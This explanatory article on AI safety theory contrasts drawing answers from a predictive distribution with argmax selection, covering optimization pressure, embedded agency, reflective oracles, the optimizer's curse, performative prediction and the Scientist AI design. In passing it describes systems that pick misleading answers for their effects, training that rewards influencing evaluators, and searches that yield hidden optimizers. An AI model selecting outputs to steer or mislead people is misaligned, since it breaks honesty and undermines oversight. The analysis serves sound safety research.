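# Drawing an answer from a predictive distribution or choosing the best one: where optimization pressure comes from

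## What is the difference between drawing an answer and choosing the best one?

A predictive distribution is the set of probabilities that a system assigns to the possible answers to a question, given its data. A weather model has one for tomorrow's rainfall, and a language model has one for the next word of a text. To produce a single answer, the system also needs a rule for getting from these probabilities to an answer. One common rule is to draw, or sample, an answer at random, with each answer's chance of being picked equal to its probability in the distribution. Another is argmax selection, which scores every possible answer and always gives the one with the highest score.

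AI safety researchers care about the difference because many of their worries concern systems that choose outputs for their effects. If the score counts what an answer achieves, a misleading answer wins whenever misleading people achieves more. A random draw uses no score, but it might not avoid the problem entirely. Some choosing might return when people bring goals to the system, when they ask again because they dislike a reply, or when engineers build long tasks out of many replies.

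### One question with four answers

Suppose a local newspaper asks a forecasting system which of four films will sell the most tickets in town over the weekend, and prints the answer on Friday morning. The figures and calculations below are illustrative and do not come from a published source.

| Film | Probability of selling the most tickets if the newspaper prints nothing | Chance that the answer is right once the newspaper prints it | Editor's rating of the answer, out of 10 | Extra tickets the answer sells at the arts cinema |
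| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequel | 1/2 | 55% | 4 | 0 |
| Comedy | 1/4 | 70% | 6 | 10 |
| Thriller | 1/8 | 30% | 9 | 20 |
| Documentary | 1/8 | 20% | 3 | 300 |

Across 800 questions of this kind, a system that draws its answers would name the sequel about 400 times, the comedy about 200 times, and the thriller and the documentary about 100 times each. A system that always gives the most probable answer would name the sequel all 800 times. If answers are scored by ticket sales at the arts cinema, argmax selection would name the documentary all 800 times, even though the system gives it a probability of one in eight.

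Drawing an answer is less accurate than choosing the most likely one. If we ignore any effect of the printed forecast, "the sequel" is right half the time. A drawn answer is right only when it matches the weekend's result, which has a chance of 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + 1/64, or about 34%. The case for drawing therefore has to rest on something other than accuracy.

### Four meanings of "best"

A different answer scores highest in each column of the table. The sequel is the most probable answer. The comedy would be the most accurate answer if announced, because people in this town go to a comedy when they hear that everybody else is going, whereas the sequel's fans bought their tickets weeks ago. The editor likes the thriller most because her brother directed it. The documentary is the most useful answer for somebody who wants to keep the arts cinema open.

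We can fill in the probability column without knowing whether anyone will hear the answer. For the other three, we need to model what moviegoers do after reading the forecast, how the editor reacts, and who then buys tickets and where. A system that maximizes any of those three scores chooses its answer based on the effects it expects the answer to have.

Announced accuracy is the easiest of them to mistake for honesty, because forecasters are supposed to be right. But in the example, the forecast itself raises the comedy's chance from 25% to 70%, and the rule picks the comedy for that reason. Statisticians call a forecast that changes the chance of what it forecasts a performative prediction. Drawing an answer doesn't automatically avoid this problem either.

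Of the senses of "best", approval corresponds most directly to current practice. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate replies and training makes the kinds they rate highly more likely. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes this as explicitly rewarding outputs for their effects on the evaluators' preferences.

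*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, makes a similar distinction in its definition of goal-directedness. It defines an agent as goal-directed if the agent breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to put high probability on what the data show is not goal-directed, but it starts to become so if an engineer gives one class double weight for no reason in the data. By that test, always naming the documentary expresses a preference about who sells tickets, unlike always naming the sequel.

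### Measuring the pressure in bits

Some procedures fall between a pure draw and a pure argmax, so it helps to have a measure of how far a procedure moves away from drawing. Call the distribution from which answers come before any selection the base distribution. For an answer *a*, let *p(a)* be its probability in the base distribution and *s(a)* its probability after selection. The density ratio is

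*r(a) = s(a) / p(a)*,

and the base-2 logarithm of the ratio gives the same quantity in bits, so that each bit is a doubling. Optimization pressure is how far a procedure shifts probability, in this sense, towards answers that score well.

A pure draw leaves every probability unchanged, so every ratio is 1 and the pressure is 0 bits. Always naming the documentary raises its probability from 1/8 to 1, a ratio of 8, or 3 bits. Always naming the sequel gives a ratio of 2, or 1 bit. This is the minimum for any rule that always gives the same answer, because the sequel is the most probable answer. Choosing the answer that scores best on a goal has no fixed upper limit on pressure. If the base distribution gives that answer one chance in a million, the ratio is a million, or about 20 bits. Quantilizers, which draw at random from the top-scoring fraction of the base distribution, cap the ratio at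 a value the designer sets in advance.

This use of bits comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) differs slightly from the density ratio. He starts with a preference ordering over outcomes and the probability of each outcome without optimization. He then adds up the probabilities of all outcomes ranked at least as high as the one that occurred, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that sum. If the films at the arts cinema are ranked by ticket sales, the documentary alone ranks first and has probability 1/8, so it scores 3 bits, as before. The thriller ranks second, and the two films together have probability 1/4, so the thriller scores 2 bits. By the density ratio, a procedure that always names the thriller would score 3 bits, because its ratio there is 8.

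The two measures differ most clearly on a blind draw. Yudkowsky's measure gives 3 bits to a draw that happens to land on the documentary, the same as it gives to deliberate selection. Averaged over all four possible draws, a system that only draws gets 3/8 + 2/8 + 1/4 + 0, or 0.875 bits. This suits his purpose, which was to say how strongly a surprisingly good outcome is evidence that some optimizer produced it, because lucky outcomes do look optimized from outside. The density ratio gives a blind draw zero, which is better for comparing procedures because luck should not count as pressure.

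The number of bits also leaves out effort and side effects, because it measures only movement along one ranking, relative to one base distribution. A comment under Yudkowsky's post imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads on its next flip. The AI can exert at most about one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds machinery around a star to make sure the coin is gone. Another commenter objected that the figure leaves out how many trials the search needed. Fewer bits can also do more harm, since one bit of pressure towards an answer that causes a disaster doubles the chance of the disaster, while three bits towards a documentary hurt nobody.

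The base distribution matters too. If it gave all four films equal odds, always naming the documentary would come to 2 bits instead of 3, even though the newspaper would print the same thing. A claim that a procedure exerts little pressure therefore means little unless its author names the base distribution and the score.

### What exactly the system draws

So far the system has drawn an answer: a film, or in the case of a language model a stretch of text. People also use "sampling" and "the posterior" for two quite different arrangements. (A posterior is a probability distribution after someone has updated a prior, the probabilities held beforehand, on evidence by Bayes' rule.)

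A system can report a probability without drawing an answer or ranking the options. Asked whether the documentary will sell the most tickets, it replies "12.5%". Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, base their proposal on such outputs. For any question there is a unique correct probability according to the system's model of the world, so a system that reports it exactly cannot substitute a reply that would influence somebody. They concede that a trained network only approximates this probability and that developers have to deal with the errors. They also mention that developers can train a network to generate concrete answers in proportion to the probabilities, in which case it is drawing answers again. Otherwise, a person who receives probabilities for four films and has one headline to write must still pick a film.

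A system can also draw a hypothesis and then act as well as possible on the assumption that it is true. This is called Thompson sampling, after William R. Thompson. In *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another* (1933), Thompson considered the planning of research, where a decision often cannot wait for more data, and saw no objection to using data "however meagre" as a guide to action. The method is now studied as a way to solve bandit problems, in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option chosen. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) uses "posterior sampling" as another name for the method, and notes that it had received little attention in work on bandits until shortly before then.

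Each round has two steps, which *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) sets out:

1. Draw one value of the unknown parameters from the posterior.
2. Take the action with the highest expected reward if that value were the truth.

The decision-maker then observes the reward, adds it to the history and draws again from the updated posterior, as in the pseudocode of *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025).

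A doctor has two treatments, X and Y, and two hypotheses about them. With probability 70%, X cures 60 patients in a hundred and Y cures 50. With probability 30%, X still cures 60 but Y cures 90. Averaged over the hypotheses, Y cures 62 in a hundred, so a doctor who maximizes the expected number of cures is certain to give the next patient Y. Thompson sampling gives X with probability 70% and Y with probability 30%, because those are the probabilities that each is the better treatment. This is why the method has a third name, probability matching.

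All the randomness in this procedure is in step 1, and step 2 is a full argmax with expected reward as the score. From outside, the whole procedure still looks like a draw, because the frequencies of the actions match a posterior distribution and an observer could not predict which treatment the next patient will get. The argmax hardly matters with two treatments, but it matters more if the doctor has a million candidate molecules. Step 2 then searches all of them and returns the one that the drawn hypothesis ranks highest. A blind pick from the list would find that molecule one time in a million, so, taking the drawn hypothesis as given, step 2 applies about 20 bits of optimization pressure relative to a blind pick. If the hypothesis badly overrates a few of the molecules, the search will tend to return one of those.

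A system that "samples from its posterior" may or may not be choosing, depending on what the posterior is a distribution over. For example, the system makes no choice when it samples which film will win. But if it samples which action is optimal, it makes a complete choice, because identifying an action as optimal already requires ranking the actions.

### The Scientist AI

The question arises in the Scientist AI, a design by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at LawZero, the research organisation he founded. In the version published in July 2026, a Predictor takes a statement and a context and returns an estimate of the posterior probability that the statement is true. An Explainer, or generator, draws further statements that might be relevant, such as a possible hidden cause or a sketch of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely those statements are to be true, and its final estimate can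 be an average over several sets of them. Code called the Scaffold calls the Predictor and controls what leaves the system. It can release an answer, withhold it, or first check the estimated harm of releasing it. Training must never favour a Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world, a requirement the designers call consequence invariance.

The difference between drawing and choosing hardly matters for the Predictor on its own, because its output is a number. Bengio and colleagues use the posterior as their standard of honesty because it has no separate policy for what to report and no downstream objective. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that having a goal requires a choice between it and some alternative, and they want to leave the part that estimates probabilities as little choice as possible. They hold the generator to a lower standard, allowing it to produce misleading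 or self-serving arguments as long as a neutral estimator evaluates them afterwards.

Users will want a scientific assistant to produce hypotheses, explanations and designs, as well as probabilities for statements they have already thought of. For each of these, some part of the system has to draw a candidate or choose one. The Explainer draws candidates, while the Scaffold can choose, under rules that its designers must write down and audit. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system built around the Predictor may be agentic even if the Predictor is not. The same tension appears in Bengio's earlier blog post *AI Scientists*, in which one network draws theories one at a time while another answers questions. He named the answering network the "AI Agent" because somebody could ask it how to achieve a goal and then act on the reply.

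## Which problems of choosing the best answer does a random draw remove?

A system that always gives the answer with the best results must first compare those results. For the newspaper's film question, argmax selection by ticket sales at the arts cinema needs the whole last column of the table, which lists how many extra tickets are sold if the system answers "sequel", "comedy" and so on. But the system will give only one answer, so three of the four rows describe things that will not happen. A good enough predictor may be able to work out in advance which three.

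*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difficulty by contrast with a video game. The player is outside the game, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to scores and look for the best input. A system that is part of the world it acts on has no such function. Its own answer is a fact about that world, which it can infer like any other fact.

### The five-and-ten problem

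In the standard example, an agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Suppose it compares the options by conditional probability and already knows that it will take the ten. It still needs the probability of each outcome given that it takes the five. This is the probability that it takes the five and the outcome occurs, divided by the probability that it takes the five. Both probabilities are zero, so the agent has to evaluate 0/0.

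That agent only gets stuck, but Demski and Garrabrant also describe one that takes the wrong bill. It is a program with access to its own source code and that of its world, which pays out whichever bill the program takes. The program searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". It takes the five if it finds a proof in which *x* is larger than *y*, and otherwise takes the ten. No such proof ought to exist, but with enough time to search, the program always takes the five.

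The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. It concerns formal systems strong enough to reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". Then:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The program will find it, see that 5 is more than 0, and take the five.
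2. The first half of P is then true, because the program took the five and got 5.
3. The second half is true as well. In formal logic, an "if" statement whose condition is false counts as true, and the program did not take the ten.
4. So if there is a proof of P, P is true. The program can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove this sentence.
5. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P. It finds the proof and takes the five.

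The reasoning is circular, because the program rejects the ten for looking bad, and the ten looks bad because the program rejects it. Demski and Garrabrant admit they cheated slightly by making the ten the default. If the program instead checks short proofs first and accepts the first one it finds about what the two bills are worth, it takes the ten, because the ordinary proof is very short. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they hardly get longer as the world becomes more complicated, while the ordinary proof does.

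An obvious fix is to keep the agent slightly unsure of what it will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) requires agents' models to give every possible history some positive probability, a condition it calls a grain of uncertainty. Including a single hypothesis under which everything happens at random is enough to satisfy it. This gets rid of 0/0, but the numbers that replace it may be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because it would be malfunctioning, so it keeps going left.

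Experience doesn't correct such beliefs, because the agent never goes right. Meulemans and colleagues prove a strong version of this for agents that are also unsure how rewards are determined. For any fixed behaviour, there are beliefs that make it the best available and that nothing the agent sees will ever contradict. The agent only has to believe that any departure from that behaviour would be catastrophic.

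Forcing the agent to try each option at random now and then produces the missing evidence, but that evidence can mislead. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, the agent is applying for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft might do the agent little harm, since the interviewer may not foresee it or may see no point in punishing a fluke. From that result, the agent could wrongly conclude that it can steal regularly and still get the job.

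A system that draws its forecast avoids these problems because it doesn't compute what would have followed from naming another film. But it can still do badly on the five-and-ten problem. If it gives the two bills equal probability and draws, it takes the five half the time and averages $7.50. The draw removes the faulty comparison by removing the comparison altogether. That is harmless in a forecast, where nobody asked for the most profitable headline, but a decision requires comparing the options.

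### Conditioning on an answer and intervening on it

Even if every option has a sensible positive probability, there are two ways to predict what would happen if the system chose one, and they can give different answers. Conditioning treats the choice as evidence about the rest of the world, including what came before it. Intervening treats the choice as a change made from outside, which affects what comes after it but carries no information about what came before.

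The classic test is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor guessed which you would do, and it put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it guessed that you would take that box alone. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and *c* is your probability that the $1,000,000 is already in the box.

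| Choice | Expected money, conditioning on the choice | Expected money, intervening on the choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opaque box only | $990,000 | *c* × $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | $11,000 | *c* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

Under conditioning, taking one box has a much higher expected payoff, because people who take one box mostly find it full. Under intervening, taking both boxes has an expected payoff exactly $1,000 higher, whatever *c* is, because the choice can't change what the predictor has already done. Philosophers call these policies evidential and causal decision theory, respectively, and have not settled which is right.

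Researchers who build formal models of agents have not settled whether to use conditioning or intervention either. Meulemans and colleagues use conditioning, partly because it lets agents cooperate with others that reason as they do, and partly because today's large predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support interventions. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses intervention, evaluating an action by simulating the world with the agent's output signal replaced. Intervention seems the better choice for the newspaper's question. If the system has tended to name a documentary in weeks when the arts cinema was holding a festival, conditioning would attribute the festival's crowds to the headline.

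A drawn forecast needs neither calculation, and drawing also makes the two calculations agree. Once we know the distribution, the particular answer depends only on a random number that is unrelated to everything else. A randomized medical trial uses the same logic, with a coin deciding who gets the drug so that receiving it is unrelated to how ill the patient was.

Suppose a system facing Newcomb's problem draws its choice at random, taking only the opaque box with probability *q*. The predictor knows *q* but can't foresee the random number, so it fills the box with probability *q*. On any given draw, the result is independent of whether the box is full, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more by either method. The average winnings are *q* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000, which is $500,500 when *q* is one half and $1,000,000 when *q* is 1. Anyone who sets *q* based on the winnings therefore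 faces Newcomb's problem again in choosing *q*. The draw removes the problem only if something other than the winnings determines *q*.

The distinction also matters after the draw if the system has to keep reasoning about a world that now contains its answer. Suppose it draws "documentary", the newspaper prints it, and the editor asks how likely the documentary now is to win. In the table, its chance after publication was 20%. A system that treated its own headline as a well-informed forecaster's opinion would give a higher figure and be wrong, because a random draw produced the headline. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) likewise recommends that a system modeling its reports as products of its own parameters treat each report as an intervention, not as evidence.

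### Asking a system what it will answer

The draw avoided the need for these comparisons because the forecast was about films, but some questions are about the system itself. Suppose the editor asks, "Which film will you name?", and the system answers by drawing from its own forecast of what it will name. If the forecast gives the sequel 50%, the system names the sequel half the time, so the forecast is correct. A forecast that gives the documentary 97% would be correct for the same reason. Every distribution is self-consistent, because the system gives each answer with the probability the forecast assigns it.

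Other rules allow fewer consistent forecasts. A system that always names the film it predicts it is most likely to name can't correctly forecast 1/2 for the sequel, since it would name the sequel every time. Leaving ties aside, its forecast is consistent only when it gives one film probability 1. A system that always names the film it predicts it is least likely to name has no consistent forecast unless it gives all four films equal probability and breaks the tie at random.

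If a system forecasts its own answer and then draws the answer from that forecast, any forecast it makes is correct. Correctness then gives no reason to prefer one forecast to another, so something else has to determine what the system says. For example, suppose there are two possible answers, and the system forecasts each with a probability equal to its share of the answers so far, starting as if it had already given each one once. This is known as a Pólya urn. Each answer's share settles in the long run, but the final value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%.

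Questions about the outside world allow fewer self-consistent answers, because readers and moviegoers do not simply copy the forecast. There may still be several, and Heitzig is concerned that picking among them is itself a choice.

### How reflective oracles use randomness

The contrary system is a version of a much older puzzle, the liar paradox, and it matters for any theory in which reasoners predict each other. Fallenstein and colleagues begin with the game of Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. When both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code and have unlimited computing power, no pair of definite choices is stable. If the first is going to play heads, the second can predict that and play tails, but then the first can predict tails and play tails too. If each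 program runs the other to find out what it will do, neither ever finishes.

The solution is an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether any program M outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, even if M itself queries the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

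Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would always answer yes and the program would always output 0. If it were below one half, the oracle would always answer no and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly one half. The oracle can then randomize, and if it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, as required. The required odds change with the threshold. If the threshold is 30%, the oracle has to answer yes 70% of the time so that the program outputs 1 the other 30%. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets all such conditions at once.

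Randomness removes the contradictions from self-reference, but it does not make the answer unique. A program that queries the oracle about itself in the same way and outputs the oracle's answer has three consistent solutions: it always outputs 1, always outputs 0, or outputs each half the time. The oracle's rules do not determine which.

A random draw does not remove maximization either. The agents that Fallenstein and colleagues build from the oracle are ordinary expected-utility maximizers. In their single-player example, action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. The agent constructs a biased coin whose chance of landing on 1 is one half plus half the difference in utility between action 1 and action 0. It then queries the oracle about whether that chance is greater than one half. If we scale the payoffs so that $20 is worth 1 and $15 is worth 0.75, the chance is 37.5%, so the oracle's answer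 is no and the agent takes the $20 every time. The choice can be random only when the options tie. In Matching Pennies, the agents play heads half the time because that makes each one indifferent between its two actions. This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. In general, every such oracle makes the agents play some Nash equilibrium, and for each equilibrium there is an oracle that produces it.

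A system that is maximizing as hard as it can can therefore still produce random-looking output. It may randomize to make its behavior consistent with predictions about itself, whereas the safety argument for drawing an answer depends on randomization that replaces choosing.

Reflective oracles are also far from practical. Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents built on them need unlimited processing power. Later work has made the idea somewhat more concrete. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to build a class of strategies that a computer could approximate ever more closely, though it could never be sure it had finished. The class includes good strategies for players who must learn about each other, even when they do not know the game.

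Meulemans and colleagues put the predictor inside the world it predicts. Where standard theory gives an agent hypotheses about its environment, theirs gives it hypotheses about whole universes, each describing the environment and the agent's own behaviour together. The agent updates on its actions as well as its observations, so an action can be evidence about the world. For instance, if an identical copy of the agent is playing elsewhere, the agent's own cooperation suggests that the copy is cooperating too. If the true universe has positive probability among the hypotheses, a condition they call a grain of truth, the agent's predictions of others and of itself converge on what actually happens.

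That condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues meet it in two ways: they extend reflective oracles to the new setting, and they build an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which predicts programs that use its own predictions. A reflective oracle may assign an arbitrary output to a program that never halts. The inductor instead leaves the probability of not halting out of its forecast, but all agents that use it must start from the same prior. Both constructions show that a predictor can model itself without contradiction, though not that a trained neural network does so.

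### Why the top estimate is usually too high

The selection of errors affects anyone who ranks noisy estimates and takes the best, so it bears on current practice more obviously than problems of self-reference do. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the optimizer's curse.

Suppose ten options are worth the same, and our estimate of each one is off by random noise that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is about 1.5 too high on average, because it is highest only due to its noise. With a hundred options, the highest estimate is about 2.5 too high on average. If we draw one option without looking at the estimates, the average error of its estimate is zero, however many options there are.

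This happens even when the options are not equally good. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate of the truly best option. If every estimate is right on average, then the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the best option's true value. That value is at least as high as the true value of the option we pick. So the estimate of our pick is, on average, no lower than its true value, and with noise it is normally higher.

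Choosing the option with the highest estimate can disappoint and still beat a random draw. Suppose the true values of a hundred options vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates add noise of the same size. The highest estimate is then about 3.5 on average, but the option behind it is worth only about 1.8. If we instead draw an option without looking at the estimates, its estimate and its true value both average 0. If noise like this were the only problem, choosing the highest estimate would still be the better policy, and we would just have to adjust that estimate downward.

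Bayesian estimates mark measurements down automatically by combining each one with what is already known about typical values. Demski and Garrabrant give an example where this also improves the choice. The true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each measurement adds or subtracts 10 with equal chance. If two options measure 9.2 and −8.9, the first ranks higher by measurement alone. But true values almost always lie between −3 and 3, so the first is almost certainly −0.8 with 10 added and the second 1.1 with 10 subtracted, which makes the second better.

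A system with an exact posterior and the right prior would thus not suffer from the optimizer's curse, even if it always chose the answer with the highest expected value. The curse applies to the extent that a system falls short of this, and Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons to expect a shortfall. Exact Bayesian estimates often take too much computation, and they deserve trust only if the prior gives some weight to how the world really is.

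The case for drawing is stronger when some errors are large and harmful. Suppose one of 1,000 candidate designs has a hidden flaw that earns it a spectacular score. Argmax picks the flawed design every time, while a uniform draw picks it once in a thousand, which is 10 bits less pressure towards it. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. They also stress that different failures tend to appear as optimization gets stronger, starting with ordinary noise. Later the search may reach unusual options where the score no longer tracks what it used to, and eventually options that exploit the score. The same thing happens when developers select hard for high scores from a model trained to predict human approval.

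A draw does not select errors, except those in the probabilities it uses. These errors still affect the answers, though a draw magnifies them less than a ranking would. Suppose that the four films each have a 25% chance, but the system gives them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Always naming the most probable film means naming one whose chance the system overstates by 15 percentage points. A draw also lands more often on the films that the system overrates, but the effect is smaller. On average, the system gives the film it draws a probability of 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 30%, which is 5 points too high.

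### Does the draw just move the choice into the distribution?

A sceptic can accept everything so far and still say that drawing an answer differs from choosing the best one only in how we describe it. Any rule that always gives the best answer also draws from a distribution, one in which the best answer has probability 1. Thompson sampling is a less extreme example, since it draws from a distribution over which action is best.

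The work on embedded agents strengthens the objection. In the design of Meulemans and colleagues, the agent has a self-model, a running forecast of its own next action. The ideal version of the agent ignores the self-model when it acts. It computes the policy with the highest expected reward, follows it, and updates its beliefs on the result. Under a grain-of-truth assumption, the self-model converges on that policy. If an engineer then removed this planning step and had the system act by drawing from its self-model, it would still take reward-maximizing actions in familiar situations, even though it no longer ranked its options.

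Their agents that need less computation also use the self-model in planning. Such an agent plans a few steps ahead and uses the self-model to predict what it will do after that. The self-model learns to predict the results of this planning, so the next round starts from a better base, and the agent comes to act as though it looked further and further ahead. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this process converges under extra assumptions, but they also construct an environment in which an agent with a fixed planning depth never reaches the best policy. Where the process works, repeated planning makes the self-model's predictive distribution more optimized.

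Whether a draw is safe depends on how the distribution came about. The self-model in this example came to maximize because it learned from actions chosen by a maximizing planner. Had the system drawn from its self-model from the start, the self-model would have learned from its own draws, and as we saw, that process doesn't favor any particular outcome.

Bengio and colleagues base their case on the distinction between predicting what an action will lead to and selecting an output because of what it will lead to. To meet their requirement of consequence invariance, the designers train the Predictor on a fixed dataset and never let its released answers generate new training signals. This also gives up the one benefit that random answers offered the five-and-ten agent, which was evidence about options it would otherwise never try.

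Training is still a search, however, so the same objection can be raised about training. Developers search an enormous number of possible networks for one that scores well, and Demski and Garrabrant warn that searching a rich enough space can turn up something that is itself an optimizer, with an objective nobody specified. Bengio and colleagues reply that the risk depends on what the search scores. They argue that scoring only the fit to fixed data does not directly favour networks that steer the world, and that such networks are rare among all those the search could find. They prove a bound on the chance of ending up with a dangerous network, but the bound assumes both that such networks are rare and that training behaves as described. They also list requirements for processing the training data but give no finished algorithm. Their argument about the design is coherent, but it does not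 yet rest on measurements of a trained system.

The sceptic is right that calling a process a "draw" establishes little about it. In principle, though, we can tell drawing from choosing by holding the evidence about a question fixed and changing only what an answer would cause. Suppose that naming the documentary would sell 3,000 extra tickets at the arts cinema instead of 300, while its chance of winning if nothing is printed stays at one in eight. A system that draws from its forecast of what would happen with nothing printed would still name the documentary about 100 times in 800. If the number rises, the system's distribution contains a preference about ticket sales, and drawing from it at random doesn't remove that preference.

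## Can a randomly drawn answer still make itself true?

In that test, the system drew from its forecast for a weekend on which the newspaper prints nothing. But the newspaper does print the answer, and readers see it before they buy their tickets. Someone who reads "comedy" and goes to the comedy doesn't know whether the system picked the word at random, so the random draw doesn't change what they do.

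*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced that term for forecasts that change what they forecast. In its simplest example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If a model predicts crime in a neighbourhood and the police go there, their presence may deter it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the follow-up research, treats both cases as shifts in the data caused by releasing a model.

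### A headline about a bank

Suppose a newspaper's forecasting system predicts whether depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a local bank this month. It can answer "run" or "no run". If the newspaper prints "run", a run happens 95% of the time. If it prints "no run", a run happens 10% of the time, and if it prints nothing, 20% of the time. The figures for this bank are illustrative.

Let *p* be the probability that the system answers "run". The chance of a run is then

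0.95*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.85*p*.

For the system to be calibrated, it must forecast runs as often as they happen, so *p* = 0.1 + 0.85*p*. The only solution is *p* = 2/3. A system that draws from this distribution gives a self-consistent forecast, meaning one that is still correct once its answers are public.

| How the system answers | How often it answers "run" | How often there is a run | How often the answer is right |
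| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draws from its forecast for a month with nothing printed | 20% | 27% | 91% |
| Draws from the self-consistent forecast | 67% | 67% | 93% |
| Always gives the answer that is more accurate once printed | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Always gives the answer that is more probable with nothing printed | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The system that maximizes accuracy after publication always answers "run", because that answer is right 95% of the time and "no run" only 90%. This makes it less than two percentage points more accurate than the self-consistent draw, but the town has a run almost every month. The draw influences events less, but it still raises the share of months with a run to 67%, compared with 20% if the newspaper had published no answer.

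This can happen without anyone wanting runs. Suppose the system starts by drawing from its forecast for a month with nothing printed, which puts the chance of a run at 20%. Its developers notice that runs happen 27% of the time and raise the forecast to match. Runs then happen 33% of the time, so they raise it again, and the forecast keeps rising towards 67%. Each correction brings the forecast closer to the observed frequency but also causes more runs. By the end, the answer "run" is 3.3 times as likely as in the original forecast, a shift of 1.7 bits, although no part of the system has ranked the answers.

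The last row of the table complicates the case for drawing. The rule in that row always gives the answer that is more probable with nothing printed. This is argmax selection, yet it leads to the fewest runs. Its score does not include the headline's effect, and in this town "no run" happens to reassure people. If printing "no run" alarmed them, the same rule would cause more runs than silence. In this example, the number of runs depends more on what the score includes than on whether the system draws or chooses.

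### When events follow the announcement exactly

Now suppose that a run always follows the headline "run" and never follows "no run". The equation becomes *p* = *p*, so every probability is self-consistent. The same was true of the system that forecast its own answers, but here the depositors make the outcome match the forecast.

If the system learns by setting its forecast to the share of past months with a run, it again behaves like a Pólya urn. It starts as though it had seen one month of each kind, so its first forecast is 1/2. A run in the first month raises the forecast to 2/3, and a quiet month lowers it to 1/3. Each happens half the time, so the average forecast is still 1/2. The average change is also zero at every later step. Each month moves the forecast less as the record grows, so the forecast eventually settles.

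Because every final value is equally likely, the town has a one in ten chance of ending up with runs in more than 90% of months, and the same chance of ending up with runs in fewer than 10%. The drift has no preferred direction, whereas a system that selects for runs would push every town the same way. But the lack of a preferred direction doesn't limit how bad the result can be for a particular town.

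A predictor that always gives the more frequent answer locks in immediately. If it breaks the initial tie with "run", there is a run, which makes "run" the more frequent answer, so it gives that answer forever. Neither this predictor nor the one that draws its answers is ever wrong, because the depositors always fulfill the prediction they read in the headline.

Real reactions are rarely this exact, and any departure brings back a single self-consistent probability. If a run follows "run" 99.9% of the time and "no run" 0.3% of the time, that probability is 0.003/(0.003 + 0.001), or 75%. Small differences in how depositors behave when they disbelieve the newspaper determine the long-run frequency, but the system may take a very long time to reach it. Even in the original example, a system that learns from its whole record needs about 100 times as many months to halve its average distance from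 67%, so chance events in the early months can matter for a long time.

### Printing the probability instead of a draw

Readers in these examples see only one word, not the probability behind it. With two possible answers, the chance of a run is therefore a linear function of *p*, and exactly one value of *p* is self-consistent unless events always match the headline. With more answers, there is still only one self-consistent distribution as long as every outcome remains possible after every headline.

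If the newspaper instead prints "45% chance of a run", readers react to the number, and their reactions need not follow a straight line. A forecast of 10% might calm everyone, while 30% might send the most nervous depositors to the bank, and the queue they form might frighten the rest. Heitzig writes the condition for a self-consistent number as

*P*(*B* | *A*, answer = *p*) = *p*,

where *B* is the event, *A* is the information that comes with the question and *p* is the number in the answer. The equation requires the event to have probability *p* once people have read that it has probability *p*.

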